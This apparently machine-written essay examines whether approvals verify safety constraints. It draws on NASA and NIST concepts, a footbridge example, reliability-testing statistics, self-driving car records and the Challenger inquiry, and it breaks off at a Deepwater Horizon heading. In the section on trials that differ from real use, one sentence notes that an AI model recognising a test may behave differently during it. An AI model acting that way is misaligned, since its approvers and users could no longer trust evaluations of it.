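# Whether approvals verify safety constraints before deployment: evidence from military, medical, engineering and AI approvals

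## What an approval says about a safety constraint

An approval is a decision by someone with authority that a plan, product or system may go ahead. A medicines regulator approves a drug for sale, a building department approves a block of flats for occupation, and a general approves an operation. Approvals often carry safety constraints, which are conditions that must be met to prevent harm, such as a fire rating or a limit on a contaminant. People who later rely on the approval are likely to assume that somebody made sure the conditions were met, but it may have been given without that check.

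Electropedia's *approval* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines approval as permission to market or use something for stated purposes or under stated conditions. According to its note, approval can be based on "fulfilment of specified requirements" or on "completion of specified procedures", and an applicant can complete the procedures without meeting the requirements.

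Suppose a town hires a contractor to build a footbridge, and the town engineer approves it on condition that it can carry 30 tonnes, roughly the weight of 400 people. The engineer is the approver, the contractor is the applicant and the requirement to carry 30 tonnes is the safety constraint. On opening day the town puts up a one-line notice that the bridge is approved. How confident a walker can be that the bridge will carry 30 tonnes depends on whether the engineer checked this herself, had someone else check it, accepted the contractor's word or waived the condition.

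### Four ways to treat a constraint

If the engineer checks the load herself, she verifies it. Verification means establishing from evidence, before the approval takes effect, that the thing meets the constraint. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* defines it as "Proof of compliance with specifications" and gives four methods: test, analysis, demonstration and inspection. To test the bridge, the engineer would put 30 tonnes of water tanks on the deck and measure how far the beams bend. To analyse it, she would calculate its strength from the drawings. In a demonstration, a crowd would walk across without instruments, and in an inspection, someone would look over the welds and read the grade stamped on the steel. These methods don't provide equally good evidence. Testing is the most resource-intensive, according to NASA, and analysis can take fewer resources but reveal less. A walker who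 hears only that the engineer "verified" the load doesn't know whether anyone put weight on the deck.

Even a careful load test can sometimes pass a weak bridge, and a test of one bridge is weaker evidence about another. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) note that inspection generally demonstrates conformity only for the items inspected or the lot they came from. NASA verifies a design once and then runs a smaller set of acceptance checks on every unit built. If the town orders ten identical bridges and load-tests only the first, its approval of the tenth rests on the first bridge's test and whatever evidence it has that the builders followed the same drawings.

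The engineer may instead rely on delegated checking, in which another party checks on her behalf. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for this field, calls a check first-party when the provider of the thing performs it, second-party when the checker has a user's interest in the thing, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still performs a first-party check, so a laboratory that takes its instructions from the contractor gives the town a first-party check. A walker can infer from an approval based on delegated checking only that somebody was supposed to examine the bridge. To infer more, she would need to know who chose the checker and whether the engineer read the results.

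The engineer may also file a letter in which the contractor states that the bridge carries 30 tonnes. This is attestation in the narrow sense, a statement by the applicant or its contractor that the thing meets the constraint. Standards bodies also use the word for an independent certifier's statement, and Carnahan and Phelps call the manufacturer's version a supplier's declaration of conformity. The narrow sense is more useful for judging what an approver knows, because the contractor gains when the bridge opens and an independent certifier, at least in principle, does not. The letter may be based on thorough tests or on nothing. A walker can infer only that the contractor was willing to sign, and how much that tells them depends on the penalty for signing falsely. That penalty has to come from a contract or a statute, since the ISO/IEC definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces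 for a European data-infrastructure project, comes with the caution that such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

Delegated checking is hard to distinguish from attestation when the delegate is the applicant. The difference is supervision. A delegate follows the approver's procedures, answers to the approver and can lose the appointment. Without that supervision, the approver has only the applicant's word, even if the check is recorded as delegated.

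Finally, the engineer can waive the constraint. Say the load test stops at 24 tonnes because the beams bend too far, and she opens the bridge anyway in time for a festival. A waiver is a formal decision to go ahead with something that does not meet a constraint. NASA's glossary describes it as a documented authorization that releases a project from a requirement. An honest waiver can leave the public better informed than an attestation, because it records that the bridge falls short, by how much, and who accepted this. The engineer might also post a steward to let no more than 300 people on at a time. That limit is a new safety constraint, and somebody has to verify that the steward turns up and counts. NASA also recognises "liens", unmet requirements that a project must resolve within a set time to pass a review. A lien is useful only if somebody goes back to close it.

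Any of these routes can lead to nominal compliance, where the record lists a constraint as met but it isn't, or nobody has checked. The clearest example is a certificate for a load test that nobody ran. A test with the wrong weights has the same effect, as does a later summary that omits the waiver and lists the bridge as "approved". The bridge may still be strong enough, but only by luck, and nobody can tell from the file. The problem grows with the number of constraints, because one signature usually covers many. The engineer may have tested the load, delegated the check of the railings, taken the contractor's word for the drainage and waived the requirement for the ramp's slope, but the notice on the bridge doesn't distinguish between them.

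### Whether it is the right constraint, and for how long

If a bridge is required to carry 30 tonnes, compliance is whether it does, and adequacy is whether a bridge that does is safe enough. The bridge may hold a standing weight of 30 tonnes without harm but sway when a much lighter crowd walks across it in step. If the engineer tested only the standing load, her verification would be sound but the bridge would still be dangerous. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. NASA makes a related distinction between verification, which checks whether the makers built the product right, and validation, which checks whether they built the right product.

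It is useful to distinguish the two failures because they call for different remedies. If the bridge falls because nobody tested it under load, the town needs better checking, but more checking would not have helped if the constraint ignored sway. The wording of a constraint also affects how much checking can establish and how much depends on the constraint being adequate. Carnahan and Phelps contrast a performance standard for a water pipe, which sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, with a design standard, which prescribes copper of a given gauge and diameter. The design standard is easy to check with a ruler, but the pipe's safety then depends on whether whoever set the standard required enough copper, which measuring the pipe cannot show.

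Some constraints cannot be verified as written. NASA's checklist for writing requirements lists "safe", "adequate" and "robust" among the unverifiable terms to avoid. An engineer asked to confirm that a footbridge is "robust" can sign or refuse to sign, but she has nothing to measure until someone replaces the word with a specific load, deflection or number of years.

A finding that was correct at approval can also stop being true. A bridge that carried 30 tonnes when it was tested may carry only 20 after ten years of rust. The standards literature uses "surveillance" for the repeated checks that keep an earlier finding valid, which can include taking products from the market and evaluating them again. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to sample them afterwards and report every year. Such monitoring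 catches deterioration and defects that the first check missed, but only once people are already using the bridge. A town can reasonably rely on monitoring and repair if the first failure is likely to be mild, but later inspections cannot replace a test before opening if that failure could be a collapse.

### Who approves what

Armed forces largely approve their own plans and equipment. The staff who plan an operation usually serve under the same command as the commander who approves it, so they share superiors and often a deadline. When armed forces buy equipment, their own checks are second-party because they have a user's interest in it. They can also have others do the checking. According to StandardsPortal's *Key Organizations*, US procurement agencies decide for each purchase whether to require a first-, second- or third-party check, and which bodies may perform it.

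In the United States, a public regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approves drugs and the riskiest medical devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes a series of approval gates, before tests on humans and again before sale, at which the developer must demonstrate safety and efficacy. The FDA approves the test protocols, can inspect a company's data and processes at will, and asks for more evidence as risk and novelty rise. The developer runs the trials, so much of what the FDA verifies is evidence the developer produced under rules the FDA accepted. In Europe, public authorities authorise medicines, but for most devices above the lowest risk class the manufacturer applies to a "notified body". This is usually a private company that a national authority has designated to do the assessment, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

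Public authorities oversee buildings, nuclear plants and aircraft, but they do very different shares of the checking. Local officials or licensed inspectors typically review a building's drawings and visit the site at set stages. A national regulator licenses a nuclear plant after reviewing a safety analysis written by the applicant. Delegation has gone furthest in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) traces the practice to the 1940s, when the agency's predecessor began to appoint individual designees. In the 1950s it started to delegate to whole manufacturers. The FAA's *Order 8100.15B* says that an authorised organisation under the present programme acts as a representative of the agency's head, and that the work open to delegation includes findings that a design complies with noise and emissions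 rules. AVweb's *FAA Doesn’t Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, an undated trade-press article, cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit body, that manufacturers do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts. Some of that work matters more than the rest, however. The law firm Adams and Reese, in *Organization Designation Authorization*, argues that delegation frees the FAA for the safety-critical and novel questions. If so, the remaining work could include most of the judgements that matter. The AVweb article gives a reason to doubt this. It cites an accident investigators' report that blamed weak FAA guidance and oversight for a missed safety test on the Boeing 787's battery, which was not a routine part.

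The developer of an advanced AI model usually approves its own release. It also tends to write the safety constraint, as part of a safety framework, a published set of rules on what the company must test and have in place before it trains or releases a model. The same company therefore often sets the limit, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. Legal duties have grown since, but the decision to release normally stays with the company. The paper stresses that customers, governments, the company's own board and staff who work on other things cannot readily tell whether the company follows its framework. It proposes that an independent party review compliance, which Anthropic and the Emirati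 firm G42 had committed to at the time, and it separates this from a review of whether the framework is adequate.

### The case for leaving some constraints unchecked

Approvers cannot check everything, and they have good reasons not to try. NASA warns its managers that verification can drive a project's cost and schedule. Delay has drawbacks too, since people walk along the road while the footbridge stays shut. Regulators are also small compared with the industries they oversee. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute put the staff of Britain's nuclear regulator at around 700 and that of its civil aviation regulator at a little over 1,000. High compliance costs can keep small firms out of a market and protect large ones. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) therefore advises US agencies to use existing public and private checking programmes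 where they can. World Trade Organization rules forbid countries from assessing imports more strictly than necessary for "adequate confidence" that the products conform, given the risks if they do not.

The builder's knowledge may be a stronger argument than money for letting it check its own work. The contractor chose the steel and watched the welding, and the engineer may never learn as much about the bridge in a week of visits. The FAA cited manufacturers' knowledge, along with its own limited resources, as a reason for delegating to them. Outside review can also do harm, because reviewers may see details of a company's security that would help an attacker. Homewood and colleagues give this warning and cite a count of 247 security incidents involving various third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. An AI company takes a similar risk with its models when it opens its systems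 to reviewers.

A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the contractor's word is wrong, *q* the chance that a test would reveal it, *H* the harm if the bridge fails, *c* the cost of the test and *d* the cost of the delay. If a bad bridge would otherwise go on to fail, the test is worth doing when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c* + *d*.

Suppose a bad bridge would cause €50 million of harm, a test catches nine bad bridges in ten, and the test and delay together cost €30,000. If one contractor in a thousand is wrong, the engineer should test, because the expected saving is €45,000. If one in ten thousand is wrong, the expected saving is only €4,500, and the engineer should not test. The decision depends on this error rate, *p*, and an engineer who has never loaded a bridge has little idea what it is. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees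 performed better when they expected an audit, so a low error rate measured under regular checks may rise once the checks stop.

According to Carnahan and Phelps, approvers generally accept a supplier's declaration when the consequences of nonconformity are low, when suitable penalties exist for selling bad products, or when those products can be taken off the market. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission already has penalties and recalls for children's products, but it also requires independent third-party testing. The footbridge is more like the toys than the coffee pot's cord. The town could sue the contractor after a collapse, but to recall the bridge before then, it would first have to know that the bridge was weak.

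## How much evidence it takes to verify a constraint

What the notice on the footbridge is worth depends on how many bad bridges contractors submit and how many of those the engineer lets through. Let *q* now be the share of submitted bridges that comply, *s* the chance that she passes a compliant one, and *f* the false-pass rate, the chance that she passes one that violates the constraint. Of all submissions, she approves a share *qs* that comply and a share (1 − *q*)*f* that do not. Non-compliance among the approved is therefore

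(1 − *q*)*f* / [(1 − *q*)*f* + *qs*].

Suppose nine bridges in ten comply and she passes 98% of those. If she also passes half of the bad ones, about 5.4% of the approved bridges are too weak. If she passes only one bad bridge in twenty, the share falls to about 0.6%. If she passes 98% of the bad bridges too, *f* equals *s*, and 10% of the approved bridges are weak, the same as among the submissions. Her approval then carries no information about whether a bridge complies, although she may look as if she is checking because she still rejects one bridge in fifty.

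| False-pass rate *f* (with *s* = 0.98) | Half of submissions comply | 90% comply | 99% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

*Share of approved items that violate the constraint.*

An engineer's approval rate is a poor measure of how strict she is. When 90% of submissions are compliant, an engineer who misses half of the bad bridges approves 93% of submissions, and one who misses 5% of them approves 89%. The difference in strictness matters more when one signature covers many constraints. If a bridge has ten constraints and these figures apply to each independently, 42% of the bridges approved by the lax engineer violate at least one constraint, compared with less than 6% for the strict engineer.

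### Counting clean trials

For some constraints the engineer can work out *f* from the number of tests she runs. Say the bridge has a span that lifts for boats, and the lock that holds it down may fail in no more than 1 closing in 100. If a lock fails with probability *p* at each closing, the chance that it survives *n* closings in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. She wants a lock at the limit to survive her test no more than 5% of the time, so she sets (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solves for *n*:

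*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

She needs 299 closings without a failure for a limit of 1 in 100, and 2,995 for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The number is close to 3 divided by *p*, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials.

Engineers call this a demonstration at 95% confidence. It means that the false-pass rate, *f*, is at most 0.05 for any lock that fails 1 time in 100 or more. The 95% is easy to misread as the chance that this particular lock complies, but that chance also depends on *q*.

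The test can also reject good locks. A lock that fails only once in 1,000 closings, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. To pass 98% of the time, a lock would have to fail no more than about once in 15,000 closings. The engineer can allow one failure, but she then needs 473 closings for the same confidence. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, call the chance of rejecting a good system (1 − *s*) the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one (*f*) the consumer's risk. A short test can keep one risk low only by letting the other rise.

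### When clean trials mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the thing under test stays the same, and that the tester recognises any failure.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the engineer runs her 299 closings over ten days, and the lock jams only in certain weather. If each day's weather determines every result that day, she has in effect run ten trials, and ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop the assumption of independence by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a run fails when the run before it failed.

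Butler and Finelli show that the estimated reliability of a redundant system can depend heavily on the assumption that its parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a control program, and the system acts on the majority answer, so it fails only if two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will coincide roughly once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes, so the true rate might be once in ten million hours, and a hundred-year test would probably still show no coincident failure. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

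The same reasoning applies to signatures. Two reviewers who each miss one bad bridge in twenty would both miss one in 400 if their errors were independent. If both rely on the same laboratory report and the report is wrong, the second signature adds nothing.

Trials can also differ from use. The engineer may test the lock on an empty, dry bridge, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. A software update can also remove one fault and add another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software, and that each new version get some road testing of its own.

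### Where testing runs out

Some constraints are so strict that nobody can run enough trials to verify them. Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years if one copy is tested and 114 years if 10,000 copies are tested at once. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

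Finding and fixing faults and then extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the first six bugs and projected that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last one would take about 340,000 years to find. As an exception, they note that the expected test time drops to 1.3 years if a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second, but it might help with an emergency device that rarely has to act.

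Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a more modest requirement or give up on measuring whether a system meets the stricter one. A third possibility is to state the number without verifying it. In slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Strigini (2025) recalls that Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, began in the 1980s to challenge the sales claim that Airbus's computerised flight controls would fail catastrophically on only one flight in a billion. Littlewood wanted to know how a requirement had become a fact. Strigini also points out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. A system may well meet a constraint that nobody could verify in advance, but its later safety record is not evidence that the approver knew it would.

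Cars have a much looser target, but testing still falls short. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, assuming it equals the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. For injuries and ordinary crashes, a few million miles could be enough.

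A short record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S'pore roads* (2026) reports that Singapore's self-driving vehicles covered 189,300 km in nine months without an accident that caused injury or death. At 95% confidence, this record rules out only rates above roughly one such accident per 63,000 km. The US rate in Kalra and Paddock's figures is about one-thirtieth of that.

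Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, by its own count. It added 50 million of those in the latest quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), so it probably passed 275 million in early July. But federal records include the death of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). Waymo may not be to blame, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death in those miles, the same demonstration takes about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

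The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its human benchmark. Waymo calculated both figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in a separate study of about 50 million miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* notes that the institute could calculate a rate only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage, which other companies don't have to do.

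Even this record covers only the kind of driving that produced it. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where the cars later had trouble. Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026) describes a recall after several cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways after three of them entered a work zone, according to the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). An approver relying on hundreds of millions of miles of city driving would have learned little about freeway roadworks.

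Waymo gathered these miles largely while carrying passengers, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to let the service start. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness through a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Proof, barriers and prior knowledge

Where trials cannot verify a constraint, an engineer can sometimes prove that the design meets it. Suppose software controls the gates that let walkers onto the lifting bridge, and the constraint is that it never opens them while the lock's sensor reads "open". If the program has a few dozen possible states, she can check every one, which covers every sequence of events the model allows, including those no tester would think of. The proof assumes that the sensor reads correctly and that the installed program matches the one she analysed,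 so she still has to verify both some other way.

Proof also restricts the design. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that proof is tractable only if engineers build the system with it in mind, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of interacting parts. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991), in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, accept this restriction, preferring techniques they can describe completely in mathematics to more powerful ones they could only simulate and test. An approver may therefore have to choose between a capable system she can only test on a sample of cases and a simpler one with some provable properties.

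A barrier means the engineer doesn't have to prove that the complicated part is safe on its own. She could fit a steel bolt that physically holds the gates shut unless the span is locked, whatever the software does. If the software wrongly tries to open the gates once in 1,000 cycles, and the bolt fails to hold once in 1,000 attempts, walkers reach an open span about once in a million cycles. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about three million trials without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take 2,995 such trials for each, at a joint confidence of about 90%. These figures hold only if the software and the bolt fail independently. If both take their signal from the same sensor, one bad sensor makes both fail. She also has to test the bolt under the load it would face when the software fails, because without that test she has only an attestation that it will hold.

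*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how such a design can reduce the evidence an assessor needs. The architecture determines how the failure probabilities combine, so she only has to do simple arithmetic.

The engineer may also know something before testing, such as how similar locks have performed. Bayesian inference starts from this prior knowledge, expressed as probabilities, and updates it with the test results. The formula for non-compliance among the approved is a simple case of this. Suppose she is 90% confident that a lock has no fault, and believes that a faulty one would fail 1 closing in 100. After 75 clean closings, her probability that it is faulty drops below 5%. If she were only 50% confident at the start, she would need 293 clean closings.

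The danger is that the assessor's confidence comes from an optimistic prior rather than from the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend and the calculation uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the most pessimistic answer. If she says only that she is 90% confident the lock fails less than 1 time in 100, the worst case is that its failure rate is just under that limit if it complies and just over it if it doesn't. Those two rates are so close that the lock would be about equally likely to pass the test with either, so 299 closings without a failure leave her 10% doubt almost unchanged. If she can also defend a 50% chance that the lock has no fault at all, the same closings cut her doubt to about 1%.

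In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) apply a version of this method to cars and find that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if the design gives strong grounds to expect safety. Those grounds need their own evidence, because a calculation based on the applicant's assurances just restates them as a number. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) judge that combining tests, analysis and good engineering practice can justify claims of higher reliability, but not claims that meet the most extreme requirements.

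An approver can also let evidence build up in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small deployment limits the early risk and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. Both this approach and monitoring a bridge after it opens work only if the first failure is likely to be mild.

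### What different studies can measure

No single kind of study estimates every unknown in the formula for non-compliance among approved items. Covert tests estimate *f* by having auditors submit items they know violate the constraint and count how many the approver passes. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 5%, auditors need to plant 59 violations, and the approver must catch every one. If they plant 20 and the approver catches them all, *f* could still be as high as 14%. The estimate applies only to violations like the planted ones, and it is too low if approvers guess that they are being tested. Covert tests don't estimate *q*, so they can't show how many approved items violate the constraint.

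Follow-up studies inspect items that have already been approved, which gives an estimate of how many approved items are non-compliant. This is usually what the public most wants to know, but it reveals little about how well the approver catches bad submissions. If 0.5% of approved bridges turn out to be weak, the engineer may be passing half of the bad submissions from very careful contractors, or one in twenty from ordinary ones. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the compliance rate before approval, for example from a random sample of submissions. An inspection after ten years will also count bridges that were sound when approved but have since rusted, and a study that follows up only complaints will probably overstate the problem.

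Accident inquiries can show in detail how a violation got through, including who held the test results, what the approver read and why she signed. Investigators who can demand documents and question witnesses may learn things that no survey would reveal. But inquiries can't establish how often violations get through, because they examine only cases that ended in disaster. If ten inquiries into ten collapsed bridges all find a missing load test, missing tests may be rare and deadly, or they may be common and usually harmless. Hindsight can also mislead. A memo about a stiff lock reads like a clear warning to someone who knows that the lock later failed, but the engineer may have received fifty similar memos about parts that never failed. To estimate how often approvers skip a check, or how much skipping it raises the risk, a researcher would also need the files on comparable bridges that are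 still standing.

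## Accident inquiries in engineering

Accident inquiries cover only approvals that ended in disaster, but they can establish who knew what when each approval was signed. The inquiries into the space shuttle Challenger, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the Brumadinho dam and the Boeing 737 MAX each found a different gap between the approval and the safety constraint. At NASA the gap was a waiver that senior officials never saw, and at Deepwater Horizon it was a document that the regulator never requested. At Brumadinho the threshold for passing changed, and Boeing changed its design after the safety review.

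### Challenger: the waiver

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments, which workers connected at the launch site with "field joints". Each joint had two rubber O-rings, so that the second could seal if the first failed, and neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to reach them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), a 1977 test had shown that pressure bent the metal parts of the field joint apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. In January 1979, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable"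 in a memo that apparently never reached Thiokol.

The first constraint to fail was the backup seal. In November 1980 NASA classed the field joint as redundant, but noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup seal once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. In 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup seal was not dependable, and that December it reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA's rules let such a part fly only with a waiver. But the Presidential Commission found that most problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall kept listing the joint as redundant. Marshall's tracking system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

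In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first ring had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded the first ring by 0.171 inches and the second by 0.032 inches. A February review had projected at most 0.070 and 0.004 inches, respectively. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, and Marshall's problem assessment committee then placed a launch constraint on the flights that followed. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a serious open problem constrained launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

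Mulloy defended the waivers at the Presidential Commission's hearing of 2 May 1986. To him, a constraint meant that managers had to present the latest observations at the readiness review and show that the earlier reasons for flying still held. He did not expect the April problem to recur. Technicians had leak-tested that joint at 100 pounds per square inch, and at that pressure the putty that shielded the rings could hide a ring that didn't seal. Testing at 200 pounds would blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. He also argued that if the first ring failed anyway, a model predicted that the second would lose no more than 0.075 inches, and tests had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. When the chairman, William Rogers, suggested that Mulloy had simply waived the constraint each time, Mulloy objected that analysis and tests supported every waiver.

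Mulloy did have an analysis, but it was weaker than he made it sound. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, pointed out that the model's curve ran through scattered data and could be wrong by a factor of two. Mulloy said he had not known this. The leak test was a bigger problem, because it blew holes in the putty through which hot gas could then reach the rings. Raising the test pressure made the check of the first ring stricter, but it also made damage to that ring more likely. When NASA had raised the pressure on the nozzle joint from 50 to 100 pounds, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Mulloy agreed that the test was one cause of the holes.

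Thiokol's Brian Russell recalled that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-open problems closed. On 10 December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, while noting that it would take some time to resolve fully. Rogers asked Russell why he had proposed closing a problem he was still trying to fix, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system recorded the constraint as closed on 18 December and the whole problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy and his rocket motor manager, Lawrence Wear, testified that they had rejected Thiokol's request and that the staff who ran the system had closed the problem in error.

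Quality staff normally told each review board which problems were open, then checked that somebody had addressed them and that the project office had signed off on the work. They raised no alert for Challenger's last flight because the error left their system showing no open problems. The shuttle therefore flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

### Four levels of signature

Three levels of NASA management above the contractor reviewed each flight. The Presidential Commission found that NASA followed each step of this procedure on schedule for Challenger.

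| Level | Approver | What happened in January 1986 | Knowledge of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV, contractor | Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol | Signed on 9 January that the boosters were ready | Thiokol witnesses denied knowing of it, though company letters cited the record that contained it |
| III, Marshall | Lawrence Mulloy | Endorsed the certificate with Kilminster on 15 January | Had imposed and waived it |
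| II, shuttle programme | Arnold Aldrich | Received the endorsements of each part of the shuttle | None |
| I, NASA headquarters | Jesse Moore | Declared on 23 January that the shuttle was ready, once staff had finished the open work | None |

The paperwork for the flight was several inches thick, but none of it mentioned the O-ring problem. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the problem and that the review record would prove it. The commission searched the record and found that it did not support his claim.

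NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall didn't. Level II was already getting less information by other routes. In 1983 it had stopped requiring reports on most flight safety problems, to streamline a programme that NASA now considered operational. Only one copy of the monthly problem lists that Marshall issued in 1984 and 1985 went to the Johnson Space Center, where Level II was based, and it went to an engineer in flight control. Summaries for higher levels also left out detail. After a cold launch in January 1985 damaged the rings, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall, with a warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. The version that reached Level I was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

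Headquarters knew that the rings were burning. At a review in July 1985, Moore heard about the April damage and was assured that the higher test pressure would deal with it. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail, describing the seals as critical but concluding that it was safe to keep flying. The commission judged that briefing sufficient to require a fix before the next flight. But Moore and Aldrich did not know that the manager closest to the problem had formally made it a bar to launch, then waived it six times.

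If they had known, they might have grounded the shuttle. But the constraint covered the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed was a field joint. Astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the commission, asked Mulloy why he had put no constraint on the field joints, since the model that had failed for one joint was suspect for the other. He replied that he had not really thought about it, and suggested that damage to a secondary O-ring had seemed new, while damage to primary O-rings had become familiar. One Marshall document describes the constraint as covering all O-ring damage, but if it covered only the nozzle joint, NASA could have met it in full and still lost Challenger.

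On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged them, and Thiokol asked for a break, during which Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and Kilminster signed a fax in favour of launching. Nobody had run a new test in that half-hour, so NASA received a new attestation based on the old evidence. Wear later said he had concluded that some of the engineers "must have changed their minds". Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, decided not to raise the matter with Level II, and Aldrich apparently never heard of it.

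The evidence about temperature was stronger than anyone in the discussion realised. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched in both warm and cool weather, so they saw no pattern. Across all flights, damage occurred on three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above and on all four launched at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, but NASA and Thiokol had the flight records before the launch.

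The next morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and concluded that the ice did not cause the accident, but it still criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. A safety constraint is meant to require proof that the launch is safe, and an approver who waits for proof of danger instead will approve whenever the evidence is thin.

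Nobody invited a safety or quality engineer to the teleconference. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's quality office reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware that the office checked.

### Deepwater Horizon: the missing document

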